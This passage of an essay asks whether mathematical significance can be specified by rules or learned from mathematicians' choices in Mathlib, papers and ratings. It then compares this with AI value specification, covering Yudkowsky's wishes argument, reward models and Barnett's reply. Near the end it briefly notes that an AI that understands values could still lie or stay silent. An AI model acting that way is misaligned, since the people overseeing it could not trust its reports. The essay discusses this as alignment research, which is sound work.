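Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) used about 250 rules of thumb instead. It started from elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and always worked on the task with the highest score for interest. One rule was to examine the inputs that give an interesting function its extreme values. Applied to the number of divisors, this rule picks out the primes, which have only two, and numbers such as 12, which has more divisors than any smaller number. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But applied to the sum of a number's digits,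 the same rule picks out 1, 10, 100 and so on, which stand out only because people write numbers in base 10. Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded in 1984 that AM owed much of its success to the programming language Lisp, in which a small change to a short definition often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics. So some of AM's apparent taste came from a language that people had designed.

Simon Colton's program HR, named after Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan, scored concepts more systematically. According to *Can AI Learn What Makes Math Interesting?*, heuristics of this kind reward short definitions, sets of examples that the program has not seen before, and wide applicability. HR produced the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors (1, 3 and 9), and 3 divides 9. The refactorable numbers up to 10 are 1, 2, 8 and 9,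 and the primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Both concepts apply to four numbers out of ten, have one-line definitions about counting divisors, and pick out a new set, so these criteria barely distinguish them. Yet primes appear throughout number theory, while only a handful of papers deal with refactorable numbers. Rewarding novelty also misses reformulations that add no new fact, which Gangloff points out can be very valuable if they shorten many proofs.

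Still, HR's rules can do better than random choice. The same article describes a program that explores arithmetic and earns a point whenever it reaches a concept on a list of 180 that people had compiled. On average, it recovered 4.44 concepts when it chose its steps at random, 8.55 with the best of HR's rules, and 23.98 with a scoring formula found by evolutionary search. That formula refers only to mathematical objects, but human choices shaped it, because the search selected it for how well it recovered the list.

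Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from the 1980s, made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It looked for inequalities between a fixed set of numerical properties and tested them on a database of graphs (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*). A later version kept an inequality only if it gave a tighter bound than all the earlier ones for at least one graph. In 1988, Fan Chung proved one of Graffiti's conjectures, that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them.

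A trivial conjecture can pass the same filter. Suppose the program has so far found only that this set is no larger than the number of points. It would then accept the number of lines as a new bound, because that bound is lower by one for a connected graph without closed circuits. The new bound holds for every connected graph with at least two points, and it is just as obvious as the first. Graffiti led to many published papers, but its users chose the properties, and mathematicians chose which conjectures were worth working on.

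### Long proofs and compression

Several recent proposals rely on the ratio of proof length to statement length, which overrates facts like the trillionth digit of pi. Hardy's fact about cubes is small enough to score by hand. A number with *d* digits is at least 10^(d−1), and the cubes of its digits add up to at most 729*d*, because 9³ = 729. For five digits the sum is at most 3,645, which is smaller than any five-digit number, and the gap widens with each extra digit. For four digits the sum is at most 2,916, so the proof only has to check every number from 2 to 2,916, one line for each. At 20 characters a line, the proof is about 58,000 characters long and the statement about 100, a ratio of nearly 600. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes perhaps 300 characters for a statement of 30, a ratio of 10.

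The ratio gets worse if "cubes" becomes "tenth powers". The same argument then has to check every number up to about 38 billion, so the proof has 13 million times as many lines, while the statement is only a few letters longer. The new fact is no more interesting than the old one. A cleverer proof would check only combinations of digits, since their order doesn't affect the sum, but there are still more than 200 times as many combinations for tenth powers (167,960) as for cubes (715).

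So the score depends on which proof one has found. Barkeshli and colleagues avoid this by defining the efficiency of a proposition P as

E(P) = m(P) / l(P),

where l(P) is the length of the statement and m(P) is the total length of all the statements in its least complex proof. But no program can compute m(P) in general, so in practice one has to use the best proof so far. The ratio does carry some information, since it ranks theorems that mathematicians have named above others in 69% of Gangloff's comparisons.

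Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Compression is all you need* that human mathematics is the part of formal mathematics that definitions can compress. Their model is decimal notation, which writes a million in seven digits instead of a million tally marks because each new place stands for ten of the one before. Definitions and lemmas shorten arguments in the same way. In Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, each extra layer of definitions roughly doubles an entry's length when everything is spelled out in primitive symbols, while the text people write stays about the same length. Written out this way, the longest entry would take about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

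They turn this into two scores:

taste = length of statement and proof in primitive symbols / length as written

interest = length of proof as written / length of statement as written

The taste score excludes some of the interest score's worst cases. Take a random logical formula with 100 variables that no assignment of true and false can satisfy. It is easy to write down, but the only known way to prove such formulas unsatisfiable in general is essentially to go through all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) assignments. The interest score would be enormous, but the taste score would stay low because no definition shortens the proof.

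Dull statements can also score high on taste. One Mathlib entry states that zero is infinitesimal, which takes 8 tokens to write and about 3.6 × 10³¹ primitive symbols to spell out, for a score of about 4.5 × 10³⁰. The high score comes entirely from the elaborate construction of the number system the statement uses. Aksenov and colleagues give their own counterexample for the interest score, the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than *k* symbols. A very large *k* can have a very short description, but the length of the theorem's proof grows at least as fast as the square root of *k*. There is one such theorem for every *k*, and few people would care about any particular one.

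Their remedy borrows from PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. A result would score highly if it compresses well or if other high-scoring results depend on it. Somebody still has to set the weights, and the scores would partly reflect how carefully people have written the proofs, since that affects their length. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) finds that Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the available compression, compared with 61% for human research code.

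### Fit with the rest of mathematics

Most of these counterexamples are isolated. Nothing else depends on the numbers that equal the sum of their digits' cubes, or on one particular unsatisfiable formula. Gowers argued for an internal standard along these lines in a talk announced in the Fields Institute's *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?* He holds that a statement's interest is related to objective features of how it fits into mathematical knowledge, so computers could learn to recognise interesting statements. He also thinks that a program that can't tell interesting statements from boring ones will be extremely limited in what it can prove.

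The time it takes to search for proofs partly supports his second point. Barkeshli and colleagues use a rough estimate in which a search with *b* choices at each of *D* steps takes time proportional to *b* to the power *D*. With 10 choices and 20 steps, that is 10²⁰ attempts. A prover that could guess the statement halfway along would need only two searches of ten steps, or 2 × 10¹⁰ attempts, five billion times fewer. Good provers therefore need some sense of which intermediate statements are worth aiming at, and the AI systems that solved famous problems in 2026 presumably have it. But this sense only helps a prover reach a given theorem, and a prover could have it in full without knowing which theorem to aim at.

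Barkeshli and colleagues try to fill this gap with tasks that any mathematician, human or not, might find interesting. One is to solve equations in whole numbers, or to show that solving them is intrinsically hard. Another is to classify all objects that satisfy a set of axioms. A third is to find out whether a simply defined set is empty, finite or infinite. An AI could draw random problems from one of these classes of problem and value a theorem by how much it helps to solve them, without reference to people. But Hardy's fact solves a problem of the third kind, since it shows that a simply defined set is finite and lists its members. A random sample of simple sets would contain many like Hardy's, so someone would have to say which sets deserve attention.

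An experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues shows how far an internal process can get once people have made that choice. In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that the number of corners of a polyhedron, minus its edges, plus its faces, is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Mathematicians eventually explained the difference with homology, an algebraic way of counting holes. The researchers gave their system data on surfaces and knowledge of linear algebra. It made conjectures, tried to prove them and used the results to revise its choices. Within certain limits, it recovered the concept of homology. Nobody rated how interesting its conjectures were while it worked, but people had picked the surfaces and already knew that homology was worth finding.

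Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a thought experiment that would settle more. Two groups of mathematicians who cannot communicate each get an oracle that answers hard questions with a proof or disproof. If the standards are internal, the two groups should develop much the same mathematics. If their mathematics diverges permanently, the standards depend on where each group started and what it happened to like. They don't claim to know the outcome, but they accept that if proofs have no special structure that distinguishes human mathematics, AI systems "must first understand us" to discover it.

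### Understanding as the goal

Thurston thought that mathematics was about people. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he starts by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems, because the second question would assume that progress consists of proving theorems. In a passage that Weatherall and Wolfson quote, he observes that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't want the list. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, also takes understanding to be what people ultimately look for in mathematics, and quotes Thurston's measure of success, which is whether people come to think more clearly and effectively.

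Thurston's own career is an example. In the 1970s he proved many strong theorems in quick succession about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the field, some of them on advice that he was leaving little for others to prove. Anyone judging the field by its number of theorems would have thought it was doing very well. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into passing on his way of thinking, and many people took up the subject.

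He also lists several ways to think about the derivative of a function: the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation, the result of a rule for manipulating symbols, and a formal limit. A proof checker needs only the formal limit, but a person who has all of them can do much more with the same theorem, partly because people are good at picturing shapes and motion. So the value of a new way of seeing a derivative depends on facts about human minds that are not part of the logic.

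Thurston is often cited, but he can't simply speak for the profession, because other mathematicians emphasize different things. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted his essay, replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had steered the discussion away from reliability and from the goal of a proof in the written record. *As Thurston Says*, a study of the essay's influence, contrasts the essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians whose use of computers gives a very different picture of mathematical practice.

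Weatherall and Wolfson add a case that no score for theorems can handle. Henri Poincaré claimed that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere must be a sphere. He later found a counterexample, which led him to the Poincaré conjecture. Work that grew out of the conjecture won Fields Medals for three mathematicians, and a fourth, Grigori Perelman, was offered one but declined it. Under a rule that rewards correct results, Poincaré's original claim earns no credit. Crediting the later conjecture instead would require a rule that recognises good questions, which have no proofs to measure.

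They go further and say the value of mathematics lies in the activity of mathematicians. On their view, a machine could write papers that nobody could distinguish from human work and still contribute nothing until people engaged with them. If they are right, no rule about statements and proofs could capture the target, however long the rule was. But a developer who only wants results that mathematicians would judge worth having doesn't need to accept their view.

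The dispute is over how much of understanding is peculiar to humans. Any finite reasoner has to compress mathematics into short arguments and reusable ideas, because even an AI a billion times faster than a person could not work through a proof of 10¹⁰⁰ steps. How much compression is enough depends on the reader. Barkeshli and colleagues remark that a superhuman AI might find a two-page account of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem adequate. The usefulness of pictures and physical analogies depends even more on the reader. Thurston seems to be right that a full statement of mathematical value has to describe human minds, but a useful part of it can be written by assuming only that minds are finite.

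### Wishes and fragile values

In AI alignment, the classic argument that human values are hard to capture in short rules comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) imagines a machine that can bring about any outcome its owner specifies. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the owner asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way. Asking for her to be alive and uninjured rules out that outcome but leaves others that the owner would hate just as much. Yudkowsky concludes that no such wish is safe unless the machine shares all the standards the owner would use to judge the result.

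*Value is Fragile* (2009) adds that leaving out a single component of human values can destroy nearly everything of worth. For example, minds without boredom might repeat one excellent experience forever. These are arguments about *complexity* (an accurate description of values is long) and *fragility* (a slightly inaccurate description is almost worthless).

Katja Grace has questioned both. The usual examples involve one writer spending about an hour on a description, but a hundred people working for a hundred years might come quite close. Machine learning might do better still. Someone who describes a face from memory may forget the nostrils, but a system that has learned from pictures of faces rarely makes that kind of mistake, and its imperfect faces still look like faces. People who argue that value is fragile also tend to assume that one AI suddenly takes over the world and keeps its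 first set of values. If people can keep correcting the AI, the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than its influence grows. Grace treats these as empirical questions and doesn't claim to have answered them.

Mathematical significance is also complex by Yudkowsky's standard. The measures from AM to compression all fail because their designers left something out, such as independence from decimal notation or a connection with other results, and each repair gives high scores to a new kind of dull theorem. One-line rules for everyday values have the same defect. For example, "Produce as much pleasure as possible" gives a high score to keeping everyone permanently drugged.

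Mathematics has an advantage for anyone writing a rule by hand, because compression, dependence and length of proof are properties of texts that a program can compute or at least estimate. Even the first draft of an everyday rule has to describe people, since harm is always harm to somebody and a promise binds because someone relied on it.

### A short core and a long list

Mathematical value may therefore have a short core, roughly that a result should compress other results and that later work should depend on it, while the choice of what to study has no short description. The imaginary quasitower literature shows why the core isn't enough. Its theorems could be deep and economical and all depend on one another, so they would do well on every measure from HR to PageRank. Their only failing is that they have no links to the mathematics people care about.

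A rule can include a requirement for such links, but then it has to identify that mathematics. This is also the weak point in Gowers's appeal to the body of mathematical knowledge. How a statement fits into that body is objective, but people decided what went into it, for reasons that include physics, teaching, fashion and which problems their predecessors had failed to solve. The full specification would be a page of formulas and a library such as Mathlib, which has hundreds of thousands of entries. That is not a short rule, but the library already exists and a machine can read it. Everyday values have no comparable library in which every entry has a precise meaning.

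This arrangement favours the best-case claim for work within established subjects. A developer can take the objects of study from the library and use the core to rank results about them, much as Graffiti's users supplied the properties of graphs and let the program generate the inequalities. The arrangement helps much less with new subjects. Weatherall and Wolfson expect mathematicians' interests to change over the next fifty years, as they have over the past fifty. A rule tied to today's library would rate new subjects lower until someone connected them with the old ones.

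## Learning mathematical significance from mathematicians' choices

Contributors to Mathlib, a library of formal proofs, mark some theorems as the main results of a file and leave the rest unmarked, which is evidence of what they value. A developer who can't say how much weight to give depth or economy could collect such choices and have a program look for the weights that best reproduce them. Gangloff did this in November 2026, then tested the weights on other libraries and on ordinary research papers.

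### Theorems that mathematicians single out

Gangloff starts from about 237,000 hand-written theorems and three ways mathematicians have singled some of them out. The notes at the top of Mathlib's files list 3,205 theorems as main results. Four lists that curators keep alongside the library, including one of famous theorems and one of undergraduate topics, contain 414 theorems. Comments in the code give names to 1,684 theorems, such as Fermat's little theorem. The three sets barely overlap, so a pattern that holds in all of them is unlikely to come from the habits of one group.

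Each theorem gets a profile of 15 numbers that a program can compute as soon as someone has finished the proof. Some describe the statement, such as its length, the number of its hypotheses and how improbable its wording is to a language model. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, how many layers of earlier results it rests on, and how widely those results are spread across the subfields of mathematics. Gangloff converts each number into a percentile within the theorem's subfield, because otherwise a program might learn only that some subfields have longer proofs and more main results than others.

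The chance that mathematicians single out a theorem is then

P(singled out) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₅x₁₅))),

where x₁ to x₁₅ are the percentiles, w₁ to w₁₅ are the weights, and *b* reflects how rarely anyone singles out a theorem at all. A computer finds the weights that make the actual choices most probable in four fifths of the files, and uses them to rank the theorems in the remaining fifth. It repeats this until every file has had its turn as a test. The method assumes that mathematicians are more likely to single out a theorem the more they value it, but not that they notice every valuable theorem.

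| AUROC of each score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof/statement ratio | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height of the tower of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Full profile | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Full profile and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

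The judge is Qwen2.5-32B, a language model that was not trained on these choices. It was given each statement without its name and rated, from 0 to 9, how significant working mathematicians would consider it. The profile does better than any single feature and a little better than this judge. When the judge was also given the proofs, it matched the profile on main results and named theorems and did better on curated lists, probably because it had learned in training which results people teach and survey.

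Adding information about later use to the profile changed its AUROC by at most 0.003. This is not very surprising for main results, since contributors can mark them when they write the file. But mathematicians often name a theorem or put it on a list decades after it appears, and the profile predicts those choices even better than it predicts main results. This is good evidence for the best-case claim, at least for theorems in established subjects.

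An AUROC of 0.783 is still modest for an AI that has to pick a few results out of hundreds of thousands. Main results make up only 1.4% of the theorems. If the scores of marked and unmarked theorems follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that 1% of the unmarked theorems pass would select only about 11% of the marked ones. The selection would contain roughly 2,300 unmarked theorems and 360 marked ones, so 13% of it would be main results. This is about ten times better than choosing at random, and some of the unmarked theorems may be good ones that nobody marked.

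The weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and build on many layers of earlier results from several subfields. They also favour explicit hypotheses and novelty. Much of this resembles what Hardy called depth. Only the sign of each weight is reliable, because some features nearly duplicate one another. For example, the number of layers has a correlation of 0.96 with the size of the proof when all the results it depends on are written out in full, so another sample of files could split the weight between these two features quite differently.

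### How much of the taste is shared

To separate common taste from particular taste, Gangloff gives each kind of choice its own weights, made up of a shared part and a deviation, and penalises large deviations. The question is how much predictive power remains without the deviation. On main results, the shared weights alone reach an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.783 when the deviation is added back. Guessing gives 0.5, so the shared weights keep

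(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.258 / 0.283 = 91%

of the signal. The figure is 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems.

The 91% figure covers only preferences that the 15 features can predict and treats all others as noise, so it is not the rate at which mathematicians agree. The shared weights were also fitted to data that included the main results. A harder test is to fit the weights on one kind of choice and use them to predict another. Weights fitted only on named theorems reach 0.706 on main results, which by the same calculation keeps 73% of the signal, so most of the taste carries over, but less than the 91% suggests.

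The two cultures that Gowers described do not show up as different weights for different subfields. Weights fitted to each subfield separately predict main results slightly worse than pooled weights, by 0.019, because each subfield supplies less data and its mathematicians apparently have no distinct taste that would make up for it. Gangloff found the same in about 30 categories of research papers. However, these tests never compared a theorem in combinatorics with one in algebra. Specialists may identify the main results in their own subfields by similar signs and still disagree about whose subfield matters more, which was the dispute Gowers had in mind.

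The effect of individual taste is detectable but small. Gangloff examined which results 500 prolific authors chose to state in the introductions of their papers. Deviations estimated from two halves of one author's work had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers from that author's field. Knowing an author's personal deviation raised the AUROC by only 0.008.

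The shared weights also work on libraries that other communities built. Five of the features exist in Metamath, a proof checker with a different logic. Weights fitted on Mathlib predict Metamath's list of 100 famous theorems with an AUROC of 0.769, almost matching the 0.778 of weights fitted on Metamath itself. But on Metamath's theorems with names such as "commutative law", Mathlib's weights score 0.416, worse than guessing. These are mostly elementary laws, which people presumably name because they refer to them so often. So we can't tell from a name alone whether a theorem is deep or just convenient to have a name for.

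### Research papers, definitions and near variants

Research papers are a harder test than formal libraries. Gangloff extracted 384,000 results from 20,144 papers and tried to predict which ones the authors stated in their introductions. Features of the statement reached an AUROC of only 0.529, features of the proof 0.626, and the language-model judge 0.669. These scores are lower than those for Mathlib partly because a paper's main theorem is compared with other theorems and propositions from the same paper, whereas a main theorem in Mathlib is compared with every small lemma in its subfield. Informal proofs also leave most of their dependencies unstated, which removes some of the most predictive features.

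To test whether the judge had memorized famous papers in training, Gangloff repeated the test on 1,418 papers posted after the judge's release. Its AUROC was 0.702, compared with 0.674 on older papers from the same categories, so memorization does not explain its success. Choices by later authors were harder to predict. The features and the judge together reached 0.601 at predicting which numbered results other papers would cite. A program given only whether the authors had put a result in their introduction, and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma, reached 0.625.

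Definitions are harder still. Mathlib's notes list 2,735 of its roughly 43,000 definitions as main definitions. The features available when someone writes a definition score 0.609, the judge scores 0.549, and later use scores 0.677. Weights learned from theorems are almost useless here, at 0.522. Gangloff also tried to forecast which of the definitions that existed in July 2024 would become the most used. Once the program had data on how much people used each definition at that date, the definition's form added nothing to the forecast.

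This was cohenmacaulay's situation with the *n*-cohesive ring, which had a form but no history of use. Gangloff suggests that an exploring AI could keep a new definition provisionally, try to prove things with it, and judge it by the results. That seems sensible for a definition that proves useful within days, but it doesn't help with one that takes generations to do so, which was cohenmacaulay's objection to Gwern.

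An AI must also decide how to state what it has found. It could prove that there are infinitely many primes, or only that some prime is greater than a million, which is also true but nearly worthless. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants like this of theorems that mathematicians had singled out, kept the variants that an automated prover could prove, and used the profile to pick out the original in each group. After being fitted on similar pairs, the profile ranked the original first in 55% of the groups, compared with 21% for guessing. Without the trivial variants, it did so in 62%, compared with 26% for guessing.

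Almost all of this success came from features that measure how predictable a statement is from the text before it in the file. Contributors write that text to lead up to the theorem they chose to include, so it reveals which statement is the original. Without those features, success over all groups fell from 55% to 33%. Even the remaining advantage seems to come from patterns in how the model wrote the variants. Gangloff refitted the weights without any specialisations (narrower versions of a theorem) and without counts of a theorem's arguments. The profile then ranked the original above a specialisation in only 16% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

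So the features can distinguish a main theorem from an ordinary lemma, but not from very similar statements. This matters because an AI can generate an enormous number of similar statements, and the proof checker will accept all the true ones.

### Agreeing with the average person

All these labels are yes or no, so they can't show how much opinions vary. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) instead asked 63 people, recruited online and with some college mathematics, to rate school competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty. They asked 12 language models the same questions, sampling each 20 times.

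The models' average ratings shared between 48% and 78% of their variance with the human averages. To estimate a human ceiling, Mishra and colleagues randomly split the participants into halves, whose averages shared 72% of their variance. The best model could exceed this because averages from half the participants are noisier than averages from all of them. The ceiling is also imprecise, with an interval from 53% to 87%. There were only 18 problems, and one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", was deliberately dull and probably raised the measured agreement.

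Most models matched the average of the human ratings but not their spread. Mishra and colleagues measured how many points, on average, the ratings in one set would have to move to match the distribution of another. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. Mistral 7B, a small model, was 12.4 points from the human distribution, and the other 11 models were between 15.6 and 21.9 points away. Pooling the answers of four models reduced the distance to about 9, so a mixture of models may represent a divided public better than any single model.

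The models also seemed to judge interest by something close to difficulty. Ratings of interest and difficulty shared 47% of their variance for a typical participant, but about 90% or more for the reasoning models. An AI that did this would overrate hard, dull calculations, as the proof/statement ratio also does.

To study the reasons behind people's judgments, Mishra and colleagues asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad to rate how important various factors, such as a simple and elegant statement, are in making a problem interesting. Their answers to each question ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times, gave only one or two different answers. A developer who trained an AI on such a model's ratings would get roughly the right ranking of these problems, but couldn't be sure that the ranking was based on reasons people would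 recognise.

Reasons matter most for unfamiliar problems. Mishra and colleagues had three models write new competition problems, removed the invalid ones and asked another group of people to rate the rest. The models whose judgments had best matched people's on human-written problems were not the best match on these. The highest correlation for any model was 0.336, which was not statistically significant. An AI that invents its own questions would need a judge that works on newly invented problems.

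Proofs raise a further difficulty because readers' needs differ. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, compared models' correct solutions to 382 competition problems on qualities such as conciseness and freedom from heavy calculation. Most of these measures were only weakly related to how often a model was right. Petrov and colleagues also hold that on four of their five measures, neither a higher nor a lower score is better for every reader, since a novice needs steps that an expert would cut. A program can measure these qualities at scale, but someone still has to specify the intended reader.

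### Learning taste in research

Citations offer far more data than any survey. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers, 32,182 of them in mathematics. The papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had clearly more citations. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the two titles and abstracts. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked that paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

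On mathematics papers, training raised the accuracy of their best model from 79.9% to 89.7%, higher than its score in computer science, physics or the remaining fields. On mathematics papers from 2025, after the training period, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.5%, a gain of nine pairs in a test of only 104. Training on computer science papers alone also raised the mathematics score slightly, to 83.3%, so some signs of a successful paper are evidently common to several subjects.

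These results look much stronger than the AUROC of 0.669 for theorems. Both describe choices between two items, but the citation task is easier. In the main test, the winning paper had at least twice as many citations as the loser and at least 32 more, whereas Gangloff's judge had to choose between results that one team had proved for one paper. Citations also measure the size of an audience, so a lemma that is widely used but little admired will collect many, as will a numerical method that engineers use. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations miss work whose influence comes late, and that abstracts omit much of what a specialist would look at.

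They also trained a model to propose research ideas that their citation judge would rate highly. Other language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version in about four cases out of five. Nobody has carried out the ideas, so this shows that language models can learn to propose ideas that other models prefer, but only perhaps that they can learn to choose good research.

Shared taste may be weaker for research that nobody has done yet. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, studied seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Their method, like Gangloff's, starts from weights for a whole population and adds a personal deviation, learned from 15 comparisons of research proposals per person. The seven researchers had sharply different tastes, and some preferred opposite proposals in the same pair, especially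 when each proposal was stronger on a different criterion.

This evidence comes from only seven people and is not about mathematics. But the contrast with the small deviations in Mathlib makes sense. The theorems in a library have already succeeded, and a good theorem often has several virtues at once. A proposal may be bold but narrow, or safe but broad, so people have to decide how much each quality matters to them. An exploring AI constantly has to make such trade-offs.

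Two further projects from 2026 had models produce mathematics as well as judge it. For *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) generated 665 problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. One language model wrote the problems and another criticised them. Both were told that a good problem should show foresight, connect different fields and be very simple to state. Chen and Jiang found that many of the problems were unknown to experts and worth studying, though they give no count. They also call the problems "not so exciting" and say that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture.

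In *COMPOSE*, Busbib and Werman (2026) use a language model to generate theorems that future papers might state, drawing on citations between papers and dependencies between theorems in Mathlib. Another model scores the theorems for mathematical content, technical depth, novelty, precision and specificity. According to Gangloff, the project also checks them against papers that appeared later, which tests whether a theorem is a plausible next step. Predicting what mathematicians will do next gives useful evidence of their taste, but mathematicians can be wrong about what is worth doing.

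### The directions nobody recorded

In the instructions they gave their models, Chen and Jiang praise the Riemann hypothesis, the Poincaré conjecture and a famous theorem that links analysis to topology, but they include no worked example of a research problem that looked promising and led nowhere. Such examples are hard to find. Aggarwal and colleagues quote David Hilbert's remark that each age's problems are either solved by the next age or "cast[] aside as profitless", and Mathlib has no section for the problems that were cast aside.

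Someone thought even the unmarked theorems in Mathlib worth stating, proving and submitting, and reviewers accepted them. A program trained on the library therefore learns which accepted theorems people single out, whereas an AI exploring mathematics has to identify which ideas are worth pursuing. A small example shows that these two questions can have opposite answers.

Suppose mathematicians consider 100 ideas. Half are deep and half are useful, and the two qualities are unrelated, so each combination has 25 ideas. They drop the 25 that are neither deep nor useful and publish the other 75. All the published shallow ideas are then useful, but only half of the published deep ones are. A program that reads only the published ideas will learn that deep ideas are less likely to be useful, which was not true of the original 100.

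Selection can also completely hide how much a quality matters. Every theorem in Mathlib has some connection to mathematics that people care about, or nobody would have included it. Since this quality hardly varies, a program can't learn how much weight to give it. The theorems about quasitowers lack this connection, but the learned weights could still rate them highly. Gangloff tried to supply the missing failures with machine-written variants, but the program learned to recognise the machine's style instead. Real dead ends would be more informative, because a competent person once had reasons to believe in them.

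Mathematicians remember their dead ends and pass some of them on in supervision and conversation. Little of this reaches print, and journals usually keep referees' reports confidential. Aggarwal and colleagues believe that failed proofs reshape questions even in work on a single lemma, but note that evidence of this is much harder to find than it is for famous historical episodes. By contrast, when a contractor chooses the better of two chatbot answers, the dataset keeps the rejected answer too.

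The positive choices are also imperfect evidence of value, and Gangloff lists several reasons. People cite and name the results of well-known authors more often than equally good results by others. A curriculum may include a theorem because it fits into a lecture, and a good result may go unnoticed in a little-read paper. Gangloff replies that these distortions affect different kinds of choice, so a pattern that appears in all of them probably reflects real value. This is a fair answer to the problem of famous authors, but not to the problem of dead ends, which are missing from every kind of choice.

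There is also disagreement about which influences count as distortions. Gangloff treats a problem's fame as part of its value, arguing that mathematicians value a solution more after a long wait. The Fields medallists who signed the September declaration would presumably object, since they valued famous problems for the new ideas behind the solutions. A program trained on past choices can't separate fame from new ideas, because the two nearly always occurred together.

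More data of the same kind would not fill these gaps, but other records might. Mathlib's version history, which Gangloff used to find when theorems joined the curated lists, also shows what contributors later removed or replaced. Programs that explore mathematics leave complete logs of their failures. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) evolve programs that score concepts and keep the ones that lead to more discoveries, so such a system can learn from every direction it abandons. But failure here means failing to produce concepts, so mathematicians would still have to review the abandoned directions and judge which ones deserved to be abandoned.

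## Learning everyday values from text and ratings

People leave evidence of their everyday values almost whenever they write about one another. Liars in novels tend to end up badly, customers explain in complaints what they consider fair, and judges give reasons for making one party pay another. Language models learn from all of this before anyone rates their answers. Some of it is very explicit, as on one Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 22,451 of these posts from the second half of 2024 and 684,360 replies that gave a verdict and a reason.

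### From examples to an objective

A model that has only learned to continue text will continue a cruel conversation as readily as a kind one, so developers need an objective that favours good answers. The usual one is a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a score. As *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the penalty for each pair is

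loss = −ln[1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))],

where r₁ is the score of the answer the person preferred and r₂ the score of the other. If the network puts the preferred answer one point ahead, the loss is 0.31, and if it puts it one point behind, the loss is 1.31. A computer adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all the pairs. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the network scores highly.

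Each choice carries little information. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that a comparison doesn't record why someone preferred an answer, how strongly, or whether they were thinking of themselves or of the public good. People also can't choose an answer they aren't offered. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that models often don't offer the answers people prefer. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers written to reflect different values, and compared the choices with what 21 language models write by default. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. A typical set of four answers from one model had a 15% chance of including any that reflected traditional values, so someone who wanted religious comfort after a bereavement would usually not have found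 it among them. Asking one model for four answers with "diverse values" raised that chance to 60%, and the researchers used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons for a dataset called Community Alignment.

Developers can also start from written principles. Anthropic said in January 2026 that its model Claude uses a document called a constitution to generate training material, including conversations in which the principles matter, answers that follow them, and rankings of possible answers. A principle can cover a case that no rater has seen, but then the training depends on how a model interprets the principle.

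### Barnett's argument and the replies

Yudkowsky used the burning building to warn about wishes that leave out most of what the wisher wants. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) thinks that language models have weakened this worry. Barnett was criticizing Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. In a 2017 talk, Soares had described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what people meant, even when their instructions were loosely worded.

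Barnett's argument was about having a function that takes a description of an outcome and rates how good it is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would. An AI that understands values perfectly may still be useless to a programmer, since it could lie or stay silent. GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because anyone could ask it how good an outcome was. Barnett expected its successors to be good enough for developers to use as the objective of another system. He did not say that the institute had expected AI to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

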